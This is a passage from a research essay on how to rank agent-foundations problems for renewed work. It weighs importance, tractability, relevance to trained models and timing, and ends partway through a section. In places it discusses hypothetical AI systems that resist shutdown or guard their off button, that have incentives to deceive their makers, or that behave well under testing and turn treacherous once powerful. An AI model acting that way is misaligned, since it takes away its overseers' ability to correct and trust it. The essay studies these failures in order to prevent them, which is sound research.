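# Criteria for ranking agent-foundations problems for renewed research effort

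## The problems to be ranked and why the question has come back

Agent foundations is research into the basic concepts of agency, such as belief, decision, goals and self-modification, mostly using mathematics and philosophy. Most of the people who do it are worried about artificial intelligence, and want an account of what an agent is and how a good one reasons that is clear enough to show whether a very capable AI will do what its makers intend. Nobody has such an account yet. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Alex Altair, an independent researcher, compares the result he hopes for with Newton's *Principia*, which let people answer questions about moving bodies, and with the Church–Turing thesis, which fixed what a computer can and cannot do in principle. He wants to use proofs to understand how systems behave, rather than to produce an AI that comes with a proof of safety.

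### Two lists of problems

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, gave the field its name and its first standard list of problems. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), a MIRI technical report republished as a book chapter in 2017, sorted the open questions under three aims. The largest is highly reliable agent design, which seeks a complete and principled account of reasoning and decision-making. It covers realistic world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection, which is the question of how an agent can reason about another agent smarter than itself. The other two aims are error tolerance, meaning designs that people can still correct after making a mistake, and value specification, meaning ways for a system to learn what its operators want.

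Soares and Fallenstein used chess to illustrate the kind of progress they had in mind. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no mere mechanism could play the game, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described chess as a search through a branching tree of moves. His description was not yet a working program, since no computer can search the whole tree, but without it nobody could have explained why a practical shortcut should work. People in the field call this kind of progress deconfusion, which means making a vague concept clear enough to reason about without yet supplying a method.

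Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, reorganized most of the same questions around the fact that a real agent is part of the world it acts on. They contrast such an agent with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable environment that could have produced its observations, gives a program of length ℓ the weight 2^−ℓ so that simpler explanations count for more, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. It is uncomputable, and it is outside its environment, like a person playing a video game. A physical agent is inside its world, smaller than it, made of the same stuff, and able to alter itself.

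Demski and Garrabrant drew four clusters of problems from this: decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation (making a successor that keeps to your goals) and subsystem alignment. Only subsystem alignment was largely new. It concerns the risk that someone searching a rich enough space of possible solutions may find one that is itself an optimiser, with aims of its own and a reason to look well behaved. It is the closest of the four to machine learning, where developers search for a network that performs well but don't know how the network does so.

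### Six problems

Six problems fairly represent the field's range, from questions with a precise formal statement to one that has hardly been stated.

**Counterfactuals and decision theory.** To choose well, an agent compares what would happen if it took each of its options. But if the agent is a deterministic program, it is logically impossible for it to take any option except the one it does take, so it is unclear what the comparisons mean. Demski and Garrabrant use the five-and-ten problem to illustrate this difficulty. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It looks for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". If it finds one in which x is larger than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

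If the statement "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0" has a proof, the agent will find it and take the five. The statement is then true, because the agent gets 5 for taking the five, and logic counts any "if" sentence with a false condition as true. The agent can therefore prove in its own logic that if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P" can also prove P. So the proof does exist, and an agent with enough time to search always takes the five. Probability theory doesn't easily solve the problem. An agent certain that it will not take action A gives A a probability of zero, so the formula for what follows from A, P(B|A) = P(B and A)/P(A), comes to 0/0.

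A related failure appears in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other but both lose if both betray. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent playing against an exact copy of itself. An agent that considers only what its choice causes will betray, because neither copy can affect the other, even though both are bound to make the same choice.

**Logical uncertainty.** Soares and Fallenstein imagine a box containing a Rube Goldberg machine, a needlessly complicated device that takes in a ball and drops it from one of two chutes. Someone who does not know which machine is in the box can use ordinary probability theory to assign odds to the chutes. Someone else may know exactly how the machine is built but lack the time to trace what it does, and so be just as unsure of the outcome. Standard probability theory cannot represent this second person's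 uncertainty, because it assumes that reasoners know every consequence of what they believe.

Demski and Garrabrant explain why a reasoner does badly if it assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as proofs come in. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no computable assignment of probabilities can agree with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory, so the reasoner starts without a correct hypothesis, and its beliefs swing back and forth instead of settling. Classical probability theory requires that no series of bets can guarantee the reasoner a loss. Logical induction, a method that Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, relaxes this requirement by counting only bets that someone could work out quickly.

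**Vingean reflection** is named after the writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is to predict something smarter than oneself. An AI that builds a more intelligent successor cannot vet it by working out everything it would do, because if it could, the successor would not be smarter. It has to trust the successor on general grounds. The natural argument is "it reasons as I do, my reasoning is sound, so its reasoning is sound", but this fails in formal logic. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently strong consistent system cannot prove its own consistency, and an agent that assumes whatever it proves is true falls into contradiction, again because of Löb's theorem. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

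If the agent instead trusts its later self without any reason, it runs into the procrastination paradox, putting a task off forever because at every moment it can count on doing the task later. Demski and Garrabrant report positive results only for limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for a "good enough" threshold. Soares and Fallenstein cite work in which much of the obstacle reappears in early systems that reason with probabilities, so it can't be dismissed as a quirk of formal logic.

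**Ontology identification** is the task of finding our concepts inside another mind's model of the world. Suppose someone wants an AI to fill the world with diamond. This is a very concrete goal, since a particular arrangement of atoms defines diamond exactly. But the AI represents the world in whatever way best predicts its observations. If its model is a program that computes quantum physics, the program may contain nothing that corresponds neatly to an atom, and somebody has to specify which of the program's states count as diamond. The task is harder for the things people care about, because nobody can define a flourishing person by a list of atoms. Demski and Garrabrant discuss a version that unfolds over time, the ontological crisis, in which an agent adopts a better model and finds that the things it valued do not appear there.

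A **corrigible** agent lets its makers correct it, including by switching it off. Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to resist, since it will do less for that goal once it is off or has a different one. The toy version is the shutdown problem, which is to find preferences under which an agent shuts down when somebody presses a button but doesn't want to cause or prevent the press. The agent will guard the button if it values shutting down too little, and press the button itself if it values shutting down too much. Stuart Armstrong's utility indifference tries to adjust these values so that the agent doesn't care whether the button is pressed, and Soares and Fallenstein rate it a partial solution. They are more doubtful about penalising deception, because the penalty gives an agent reason to look for manipulations that fall outside the definition. They want a way of reasoning that gives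 the agent no motive to deceive.

**Metaphilosophy** asks what makes philosophical reasoning correct. Neither list includes it under that name. The closest problem on either list is what Soares and Fallenstein call normative uncertainty, the question of what one ought to do when unsure what one ought to do. They class it as a philosophical problem and the others as technical. Suppose people ask a very capable AI how much weight to give the interests of future generations, and it returns a long argument for a startling answer. They could check a mathematical proof line by line, but there is no agreed procedure for telling a sound philosophical argument from one that merely persuades.

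Soares and Fallenstein pass on Nick Bostrom's suggestion that the system work out what its operators would conclude if they had more information and more time to think. Someone must still define what counts as thinking well during that extra time. A comparison that Soares and Fallenstein draw in another context applies here. People can ask a machine for better approximations to Bayesian inference because probability theory defines what to approximate. Before probability theory existed, a request for "good ways to revise your confidence" would have been far harder to delegate to a machine, and philosophy still lacks a comparable theory.

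### How the work was set aside

According to MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, which chief executive Malo Bourgon published in January 2024, agent foundations became the institute's main focus in 2013, but from 2017 to 2020 the institute prioritized a new set of research directions that involved much more engineering. At the end of 2020, Nate Soares, co-author of the 2014 agenda, wrote that this newer push had "largely failed". Agent foundations had thus lost its leading position at MIRI several years before most people had heard of a language model, the kind of AI that learns by predicting text. Elsewhere, alignment researchers increasingly worked on language models directly, where they could run experiments. Altair remarks that far more people study machine-learning systems than work on agent foundations.

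In its January 2024 statement, MIRI then lowered the priority of all research. Its aims were now to seek an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, to explain the danger to a wide public, and to maintain a research portfolio, with the first two likely to take priority over the third. Bourgon gave two main reasons. OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some at MIRI more than they expected, and made them think it more plausible that someone could build a catastrophically dangerous system with few or no new ideas. Politicians and the public had also been more willing to listen than MIRI had expected. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median respondent expected artificial general intelligence within nine years. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described public communication and policy change as the "top priority",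 without qualification.

The Agent Foundations team left MIRI at the end of June. MIRI (2024) explained in its June newsletter that Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who set up the team, had grown steadily more pessimistic about such work producing significant results in the time available. The leadership had considered keeping the team as an independent group under MIRI's legal and financial umbrella but decided against it. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) wrote in August that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and was returning to his research even though he had not yet found funding.

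MIRI's stated reason was about time. The same newsletter praises the team for tackling "one of the most crucial challenges humanity faces today", so MIRI's leaders had not decided that the problems were unimportant or misconceived. A reader commenting on the copy of the newsletter on the discussion site LessWrong objected that a pause in AI development is worth having because of what people do with the extra time, and asked why an organisation that campaigns for a pause would decline to sponsor research on the problems it thinks need solving. A small organisation may reasonably put everything into winning the pause first, but that gives nobody else a reason to leave the problems alone. Some within MIRI also disagreed, and a dissenting note in the January statement argued that research remained MIRI's greater comparative advantage and that its experience in agent foundations could help to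 produce theoretical frameworks for regulators.

### Who works on it in 2026

Some of the work continued without MIRI. Dovetail, a research group that Altair leads, advertised a ten-week fellowship in 2026 for UK residents with graduate-level mathematics. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of speculative research, funds the fellowship. According to the notice in the 22 April bulletin of the Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026), applicants needed strong mathematical research ability but no previous experience of AI safety.

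Dovetail's research overlaps only partly with the older lists. Altair's own agenda starts with more basic questions about what optimisation is and how to tell whether a machine-learning system contains an optimiser or an agent. He leaves decision theory aside, partly because MIRI has covered it comparatively well and partly because it has never much interested him. Another member on Dovetail's list of people has interests that include ontology identification. In *About this wiki*, Altair calls the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that its researchers do not yet agree on the basic objects of study, and says this is one reason a tidy outline of the group's programme is hard to write.

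Work close to the MIRI tradition also continues. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines the problem of AIXI's position outside its world. The obvious repair is to let the agent predict its own actions by the same rules it uses to predict its observations. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this fails, and the paper sets out to analyse the case in detail. A survey of alignment research for 2025 lists nine agendas under *Theory*, including agent foundations itself, "tiling agents" (the study of agents that stay aligned as they modify themselves, which continues work on Vingean reflection) and corrigibility.

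Altair works on agent foundations, but he thinks one more person would, on average, do more good by helping to slow AI down. He stays with theory because that is what he is good at. His view is a useful check on enthusiasm, but it concerns the average recruit and the field as a whole, so it does not help someone choose a problem once they have decided to do or fund theory.

### A rule for choosing, and two things it can hide

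The usual tool for that choice is a product:

value of extra work = importance × tractability × neglectedness

It comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, used the three factors to select the causes it would fund, and 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives careers advice, spread them under the names scale, solvability and neglectedness. For research problems they can be defined as follows. Importance is how much worse the expected outcome is if the problem is unsolved when it matters. Tractability is how much a given amount of extra work raises the chance of a solution in time. Neglectedness is how little work the problem gets now and would get without a deliberate push; it counts in a problem's favour because the first few researchers in an area tend to find the easiest results. The factors multiply,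 since a problem that nobody can make progress on is a poor investment however much depends on it. (A stricter version defines each factor as a rate, so that the units cancel.)

Soares and Fallenstein used similar criteria in 2014, when they picked problems that were tractable and "uncrowded". They added two tests, one of which was that the work could not safely be left to machines. Agent foundations needs additions like these because the product does not explicitly include two questions that divide the field's supporters and critics.

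One criterion is relevance to trained systems, meaning AIs whose behaviour comes from optimising a network on data or reward rather than from a decision procedure their makers wrote out. The five-and-ten result is a theorem about an agent that searches for proofs. It may point to a difficulty that any reasoner with enough self-knowledge must overcome, in which case it bears on trained systems too. It may equally apply only to one peculiar design that nobody will build. Someone can agree that bad decision theory in a powerful AI would be a disaster, and that mathematicians could make progress on the theory, but still doubt that the progress would ever apply to a real network.

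The other question is timing. Soares and Fallenstein expected their research to help whether smarter-than-human systems arrived in ten years or in a hundred. MIRI's leaders in 2024 treated the date as close to decisive. The ranking depends heavily on the handover, the point at which AI systems rather than people do most of the research that shapes later AI systems. A problem that those systems could safely solve for us could be deferred, and human work on it now may add little. Some theorems about logical uncertainty might fall into this class. Corrigibility looks like a bad candidate for deferral because, as Soares and Fallenstein argued, people cannot safely give any task to a capable agent that has incentives to deceive them, including the task of removing those incentives.

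Both questions could be folded into the three factors, whose definitions already contain the words "when it matters" and "in time". But a low score would then hide the judgement behind it. MIRI's leaders in 2024 and a critic who thinks that proof-searching agents have nothing to do with neural networks would both give the five-and-ten problem a low total. A ten-year halt to AI development would give MIRI's leaders a reason to raise their score, but it wouldn't change the critic's.

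## Importance: what goes wrong if a problem stays unsolved

The importance of a problem is the difference between two expected losses:

importance = (expected loss if the problem is unsolved when it matters) − (expected loss if it is solved)

A problem's importance is the expected loss if it stays unsolved minus the expected loss if it is solved. People who argue for a problem usually describe the first loss, in a story where something terrible happens because nobody had the solution. The second is easier to forget. Let C be the loss from a catastrophe, q the chance that developers avoid it if they have solved the problem, and s the chance that they avoid it if they haven't. The expected loss is (1 − s)C without the solution and (1 − q)C with it, so the problem's importance is (q − s)C.

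Someone who thinks there is no hope without a solution sets s at about zero. That alone doesn't make the problem very important, because q may be low as well. If developers must also solve five other hard problems, q might be one in ten. Solving this problem would then be worth a tenth as much as preventing the catastrophe, even though developers can't succeed without it.

A problem can be deep or enjoyable without being important. The argument from Löb's theorem to an agent that always takes the five-dollar bill would be just as surprising if nobody ever built an AI. Richard Ngo praises agent foundations highly in *What just happened?* (2026), his history of the alignment field. An early contributor to the field replied in the comments that agent foundations is "only" an extremely fun area of mathematics and philosophy, with little connection to the AIs now under development, and left it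 to others to decide whether it deserves money.

Educational value is the easiest of these to confuse with importance, since it does affect safety. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher who surveyed ten research areas in 2020, rated each area's helpfulness separately from its educational value, meaning how much more effective a researcher worried about human survival becomes by studying it. He rated agent foundations highest of the ten for educational value and much lower for helpfulness. Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, made a similar separation in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017). He expected most of the value of his organisation's grants to come from increasing the number of people who understand both machine learning and its risks, and he thought MIRI's theory did poorly on that count because it had attracted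 few AI researchers. Dewey was considering how many people the subject draws in, rather than what a motivated person learns from it. Neither benefit counts towards importance, because people can get both from a problem that nobody ever solves.

### Four arguments for a theory of agency

Supporters of highly reliable agent design have given several reasons for thinking it important, often without separating them. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) sorted these reasons into four arguments after reviewing published and informal writing and consulting people who had taken a position.

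The most modest argument is **incidental utility**, which holds that the research improves people's understanding of some topics relevant to AI safety. Wei Dai, a cryptocurrency pioneer who writes about AI safety, has argued that decision theory helps people see how an AI with a flawed decision procedure might fail. This is true if the theory would help someone understand even one such failure. The argument doesn't require comparing the research with anything else or claiming that alignment fails without it, so the loss from leaving a problem unsolved could be large or tiny. That makes the argument easy to defend but not much use for ranking.

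People who make the other three arguments hold the much stronger view that agent foundations is the most important kind of AI safety research and that nobody can align a smarter-than-human system without it. In the terms above, they put s near zero and the loss near C.

The **deconfusion** argument is that people are too confused about minds, agents and counterfactuals to align a powerful AI, and can become less confused by working on the confusion directly. MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky compared the present situation to building a Moon rocket before inventing calculus. The argument depends on confusion about agency being a main reason why alignment would fail, and on even a loose understanding, short of an exact theory, helping engineers find and fix faults. Ngo objected in 2020 that other research, including work on machine learning safety, also makes people less confused, which would raise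 s.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that a loose understanding is too remote from any working AI to help. To explain his point, Rice and Manheim call a theory precise if it still holds after two or more steps of abstraction or inference, and imprecise if it survives at most one. Their example comes from economics, where a precise theory would let someone reason from personal preferences through markets to inflation and recessions. An imprecise theory works more like an analogy, which helps with the case at hand but can't be built on.

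Supporters of **precise specification** want a theory exact enough for someone to build an agent from the ground up and know how it reasons. They have the same loss in mind, but their argument also requires that such a theory exists, that researchers find it, and that developers can use it. Shah doubts that MIRI's theories can ever be that exact. Paul Christiano, who developed some of the main ideas for aligning machine-learning systems, suspects that the details of good reasoning are "messy". When a commenter raised a similar doubt in 2026, Ngo replied that physics must have looked just as messy before Newton, and that it is hard to tell a messy subject from one that nobody understands yet. Dewey worried instead that a precise theory might exist but take too many resources to apply to a practical system.

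The most ambitious argument is **prediction**. Its supporters want a theory that can predict roughly how any agent will act, even an opaque neural network. Rice and Manheim use logical notation to contrast this with precise specification. Let P(x) mean that people can understand and predict, to their satisfaction, how the AI system x will act. Precise specification requires a theory that makes P(x) true for at least one advanced system (∃x P(x)), while prediction requires a theory that makes it true for all of them (∀x P(x)).

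A theory of every agent is much harder to find, but it would also do more good. If researchers know how to build one safe design and a rival company builds a different system, the danger from that system remains, so q may stay low. A theory of every agent would cover the rival's system too. John Wentworth, an independent researcher who works towards such a theory, compares it to statistical mechanics. In principle statistical mechanics adds nothing to quantum mechanics, but in practice physicists could predict little of interest without it. According to Rice and Manheim, nobody at MIRI seems to have made the prediction argument, although some critics appear to think MIRI relies on it.

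All four arguments fail if there is no alignment problem to solve. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that people competent enough to design an advanced AI would be competent enough to test it, and that an AI clever enough to cause a catastrophe could understand what its makers meant. If he is right, s is already close to one and no problem in agent foundations has much importance.

Rice and Manheim combine the conditions, leaving out incidental utility, into one logical expression. In slightly compressed form, the research programme is promising if

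AI safety matters AND other research on machine-learning safety is not promising AND (an imprecise theory helps OR (a precise theory can be found AND it helps) OR a theory that predicts any agent can be found)

Whether people can find a theory is a question of tractability, and whether it helps with the AIs companies build is mostly a question of relevance. The first two conditions bear most directly on importance, and a yes or no is too coarse for them. Someone who gives the rest of safety research a 40% chance of success doesn't consider it hopeless, but still leaves plenty of room for a theory of agency to reduce the risk.

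### Dewey's version of the case, and Soares's reply

Dewey and his colleagues spent over 100 hours trying to write down detailed arguments for MIRI's research. None seemed to capture MIRI's views well or persuaded them, so Dewey fell back on a simple version:

1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact on the world, and with many plausible systems people will be unable to intervene once the system is capable enough.
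2. Without a satisfying description of how an AI should reason and make decisions, developers don't know what they are doing and will probably make many mistakes in its design.
3. Even minor mistakes in the design are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.
4. Developers without such a description will therefore probably cause a catastrophe, and the right way to avoid one is to understand what they are doing, beginning with the description.

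Dewey accepted that the impact would be huge and that, for certain systems, people would lose the chance to intervene. He also agreed that people should be very worried about an advanced AI if they can't describe what it is doing in a way that makes them confident in it. But he doubted that the description had to be a complete set of axioms for good reasoning, which was what MIRI was looking for. He gave only about a 25% chance that such axioms would apply to advanced AI systems, for reasons that concern relevance more than importance.

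Dewey took his alternative largely from Christiano. Developers could train a system to reason in ways that match human examples or that people approve of. The system could then reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people had endorsed. Developers could also train it to notice unfamiliar situations and check with people before acting. Dewey thought these learning tasks were not many orders of magnitude harder than the ones AIs already did well.

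Dewey disagreed with MIRI most about minor mistakes, agreeing only that *some* plausible mistakes would be catastrophic. Christiano had argued that a system with even a rough model of what people want would avoid killing its user, and would ask what to do instead of manipulating anyone. He described the right behaviour as the centre of a "massive crater" of behaviours that are good enough and that lead towards it over time, so developers would only have to land somewhere in the crater. Dewey added that if a lack of basic theory left people exposed to many unforeseen problems, some would probably appear early, in systems too weak to do great harm. He made an exception for what Nick Bostrom calls treacherous turns, which are failures that appear only once a system is very capable.

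Dewey also counted the lack of support from AI researchers against MIRI's conclusion. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its own technical advisers to review five of MIRI's papers, and the reviews gave it the impression that the research had little potential to reduce the risk compared with other technical work. Dewey acknowledged MIRI's decision theory as a counterexample to this way of judging, because he was fairly sure it was a significant advance in philosophy, yet few professional philosophers had taken it up. A commenter noted that all four technical advisers either had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach based on it, so they may have shared a blind spot.

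Dewey gave about a 20% chance that the theory would significantly help developers build aligned AI if it became mature and people did relatively little other alignment research. Once he allowed for other research, this fell to about 10%, so he evidently expected that research to make the theory unnecessary in about half the cases where it would otherwise have helped. The estimate doesn't directly measure importance, because it includes his doubts about relevance and because helping significantly is less than preventing a catastrophe. Even so, a one in ten chance of helping with a problem this large is worth a lot. Dewey favoured funding some of the work, partly because few others would. One commenter thought that anyone who accepted the 10% should want as many people working on the problem as were available.

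Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, commented on the post that Dewey had given a decent summary of MIRI's reasons, but he reworded the premise about minor mistakes. He said that developers can make many early design choices that look small but leave the finished system extremely hard to align. He compared these to the decision by the designers of the programming language C, in the early 1970s, to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. That decision was still causing security holes in programs decades later.

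Soares did not expect the code of an advanced AI to be free of bugs or proven safe. He thought a serious flaw would most likely mean the system didn't work. If a careful team failed, he thought it would most likely be because they never reached advanced AI, or because they built a plainly misaligned system and couldn't find a way to fix it in a reasonable time.

The new wording makes the premise easier to believe, but the premise does not lead to catastrophe by itself, because a team that can see its system is misaligned can decline to release it. Disaster follows only if the team releases it anyway, or if a less careful competitor releases a misaligned system first. The importance of the theory then depends on how long the world can wait for it. If every developer could stop for twenty years, lacking the theory might mean losing twenty years of benefits from AI, which is a serious loss but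 far smaller than C, whereas in a close race it could mean losing nearly everything.

Soares also wanted less emphasis on unforeseen problems. He wrote that MIRI chose a problem because it expected a solution to help with many kinds of failure at once, including ones people could already predict. He gave the example of logical uncertainty, which any system that reasons realistically about the physical world will face. People need to understand how the system handles it to tell whether the system is pursuing the intended goal. Dewey replied that this looked like a problem MIRI had chosen *without* a concrete failure in mind. Soares then listed some predictable failures, such as a system with reason to mislead its programmers, or one whose goal matches the intended one only while the system is weak. He maintained that basic theory helps with them all "in a gestalt way", and that there is usually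 no simple link between a particular problem and a particular failure.

This may well be right, since probability theory has helped engineers in the same diffuse way. But it makes ranking much harder. If the benefit comes from the theory as a whole, nobody can say how much worse things would be if only logical uncertainty stayed unsolved.

In the same comment thread, Christiano proposed narrowing the choice by working on the difficulties that his approach shares with MIRI's before working on decision theory or logical uncertainty. He thought the two approaches shared several difficulties. For example, idealised methods of learning from experience have reliability problems much like those of machine learning. A problem that comes up whichever approach succeeds has a lower s than one that developers can avoid by changing approach. Wentworth uses a related idea to choose problems.

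### The test on Vingean reflection

Vingean reflection is a good test because people can at least tell a definite story about what goes wrong. If nobody finds a theory of how to trust a smarter successor, the path to disaster might run as follows:

1. Researchers have no account of when an agent is justified in trusting a smarter successor.
2. An AI with acceptable goals takes over the design of its successors, and people stop checking each one thoroughly.
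3. The AI can't work out everything a successor would do, so it relies on rougher evidence, such as tests or the successor's resemblance to itself.
4. On that evidence it approves a successor whose goals differ from its own in a way that matters.
5. Nobody notices in time, and the successor is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.

The weakest step in the argument is from relying on rougher evidence to approving a bad successor. People constantly hand power to others they can't fully predict, without proof that they can be trusted. The results are mixed, but an AI might have much better evidence, because it could run millions of tests on its successor and examine its internal workings. The Löbian obstacle also suggests a different failure, in which an agent that insists on proving its successor trustworthy never builds one. That is a loss of capability, much like the system in Soares's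 account that doesn't work, whereas a catastrophe requires the agent to trust its successor too easily.

A supporter can answer that tests are least reliable where they matter most, because a successor could behave well under testing and differently once it has real power. Dewey conceded that treacherous turns would not appear in earlier systems. A successor's resemblance to its predecessor is not much safer as evidence, since a small difference in goals may have large effects in a more capable agent. So the link may hold, but nobody has shown that a formal theory would catch the bad successors that tests miss.

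Small risks also add up over a series of successors. Suppose, for illustration, that each new generation has a 2% chance of ending up with dangerously different goals, independently of the others. The chance of getting through 20 generations safely is then 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. If a theory cut the risk per generation to 0.2%, that chance would rise to about 96%.

But the theory produces that gain only if the first AI had acceptable goals. The gain is about 15 points if the chance of that is one in two, and about 3 points if it is one in ten. When the first AI has bad goals, a theory of trust helps it pass them on intact. The importance of Vingean reflection therefore depends heavily on whether people solve other problems, such as corrigibility.

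Critch gives another reason to care about Vingean reflection. He thinks most of MIRI's 2014 agenda is about making an AI system do what people want, but Vingean reflection may be an exception, because any part of society that reasons about society as a whole needs something like it. A government trying to understand an economy full of AIs is also reasoning about something more complex than itself. This use doesn't depend on an AI designing its successor, so it avoids the weakest step in the argument, but nobody has yet explained how a failure here would lead to a particular disaster.

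### One million safe operations

Critch makes a more general argument, based on repetition. He writes that agents and their decisions are the building blocks of society, and that people will probably create or allow a very large number of them. Suppose AI systems carry out some kind of operation a million times, and a single failure could lead to human extinction. Critch calculates that people would need to be about 99.99994% sure, on average, that each operation is safe to be just 55% sure that all of them are.

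The calculation is correct. If each operation is safe with probability p, all of them are safe with probability p^1,000,000. Setting this equal to 0.55 gives p = 0.55^(1/1,000,000) ≈ 0.9999994, so the allowed risk per operation is about 6 in 10 million. Critch makes an error in a related calculation about harms that accumulate, such as pollution. He writes that each of a million operations must cause at most 0.00001 units of harm on average to keep the total below 100 units. The correct limit is 100 / 1,000,000 = 0.0001 units, so his is ten times too strict.

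The 99.99994% figure rests on some strong assumptions. One is that a single failure does irreparable damage, which is true of extinction but not of most accidents. Another is that the operations fail independently, or that p is each operation's chance of being safe given that all the earlier ones were. If the million operations come from copies of one program that share every flaw, they might all be safe or all fail together, so being 55% sure of one operation would mean being 55% sure of them all. At the other extreme, where no two failures ever coincide, each operation needs a 99.999955% chance of being safe, slightly higher than Critch calculated. Real AI systems fall between these extremes, since many copies share a design but work in different circumstances.

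Testing can't easily provide this much confidence. If an operation succeeds in 1,000 independent trials, a statistician can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 0.3% of the time, but that limit is still some 5,000 times the risk allowed in Critch's calculation. Critch also points out that conditions may change after the trials. A sound general theory could help because it would cover all the operations at once. Someone who is 90% sure that a safety proof applies to every operation can be at least 90% sure of the whole million. The arithmetic is a good reason to want some kind of theory, but it doesn't show which problem in agent foundations the theory should solve.

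### When a solution could make things worse

Someone may also use a solution to do harm, so (q − s)C can be negative. Critch calls agent foundations "key to the foundations of AI safety and ethics" but also open to misuse, and his helpfulness ratings take harmful applications into account. An advertising company that understood human decisions extremely well could gain unreasonable control over public opinion. A developer might use the same insights to build a highly capable decision-making system whose aims are incompatible with human survival.

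Critch recommends choosing carefully where to apply fundamental results. He expects more good than harm from using them to make AI systems easier to understand, fairer and more accountable, but doesn't think using them to speed up machine learning in general is obviously good. He doesn't conclude that researchers should work in secret because, he writes, fundamental results are hard enough to communicate on purpose, let alone by accident.

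Dai also worries that better theory could bring powerful AI sooner, leaving less time for alignment, or could advance AI's abilities more than its safety. Rice and Manheim report that Dai gave this as a reason for stopping his work on decision theory. A commenter on Dewey's post described MIRI as fairly optimistic that fundamental insights would produce AI that is "just plain better", so that developers would adopt the safer design willingly. But if the insights do make AI better, careless developers could use them too.

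Ngo takes the opposite view. He considers agent foundations the only part of alignment research that is reliably good to promote in general, because no other part consistently aims at deep scientific understanding. His main evidence is the record of more practical alignment research. *Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026), the second part of his history, argues that researchers who took this approach played a major role in advancing AI over the past decade and helped the three leading companies push towards general AI in the name of safety.

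Commenters on the first part doubted that theory would be any different. One asked for an example of an insight that would help alignment but not help build more capable AI. Another argued that science is *more* likely than engineering to speed up AI, since its results apply more widely. Ngo accepted that he had left a "deep gap" in his argument, and said he had intuitions about why conceptual work favours alignment but had yet to explain them. Agent foundations has contributed little to AI's abilities so far, but its critics would say it has contributed little to anything, so this is only weak evidence that such work favours alignment.

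The balance probably differs from problem to problem. Soares hoped that a good account of logical uncertainty would be useful in machine learning much as probability theory has been, and probability theory has made AI more capable as well as easier to understand. Corrigibility looks safer, since a way to make an AI accept correction does not obviously make it cleverer, but it could still bring powerful systems into use sooner. Critch raises this objection to research on keeping AI reliable in unfamiliar conditions. He expects companies to release a system once it is reliable enough, so progress mostly makes the release happen sooner. Similarly, a company that had only been waiting for a dependable off switch might release its system once the shutdown problem was solved.

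## Relevance to systems produced by training

A solution to the shutdown problem is useful to a company only if it applies to the AI the company has built. Suppose a mathematician finds preferences under which an agent neither stops people from pressing its shutdown button nor presses it itself. An engineer cannot write those preferences directly into a language model, because the model has no list of preferences to edit. Training adjusted billions of numbers until the model's outputs scored well, and any preferences the model has are somewhere in those numbers.

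When people argue about whether a theory is "relevant" to such a system, they may mean at least three different things.

Trained systems may already have what the theory describes. Cole Wyeth, a theorist, predicted that language models could predict the universal distribution reasonably well without extra training for the task. This distribution, which AIXI uses, gives simple programs more weight than complicated ones. In a comment on Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025), Wyeth reported that language models apparently can do this, though he called the evidence "very loose".

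Training may push systems towards what the theory describes, even if they don't fit it yet. The usual example is an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Someone can charge it a small fee for each swap and repeat the cycle until it has no money left. If developers reward a system for making money, training should remove such cyclic preferences. But it will do so only where they reduce reward, so a system can keep any inconsistency that never comes up in training.

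An agent-foundations theory may give engineers something to measure or train for, even if no trained system resembles the theory's ideal agent. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of alignment, gives the example of Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. Mathematicians can prove that it converges on the right values, but the table is impractically large for most tasks. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network. Nobody has an equivalent proof for deep Q-learning, but its designers worked by analogy with the table-based version, which they understood.

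A problem can pass one of these tests and fail the others. The agent in the five-and-ten problem chooses by searching for proofs about itself. Language models don't choose that way, and it is hard to see why training would make them. But an engineer could still base an experiment on the theorem by giving a model persuasive evidence that it will take the worse of two options and seeing whether it does. The universal distribution might describe how models pick up patterns without helping anyone make them safe. If circular preferences are common in today's systems but rare in later systems, a theory of coherent agents would be wrong about today's systems but right about the ones it needs to describe.

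The tests also separate some of the four arguments for highly reliable agent design that Rice and Manheim distinguished. Predicting what an arbitrary network will do requires a theory that describes trained systems, but building a safe agent from scratch does not, provided developers are willing to build that agent instead.

### When nobody writes the top level

People who tried to identify MIRI's reasons for its research distinguished two levels at which an AI can reason. The designers understand top-level reasoning because it runs on algorithms they chose and can explain. The top level produces subsystem reasoning, which the designers don't, by default, understand as an algorithm.

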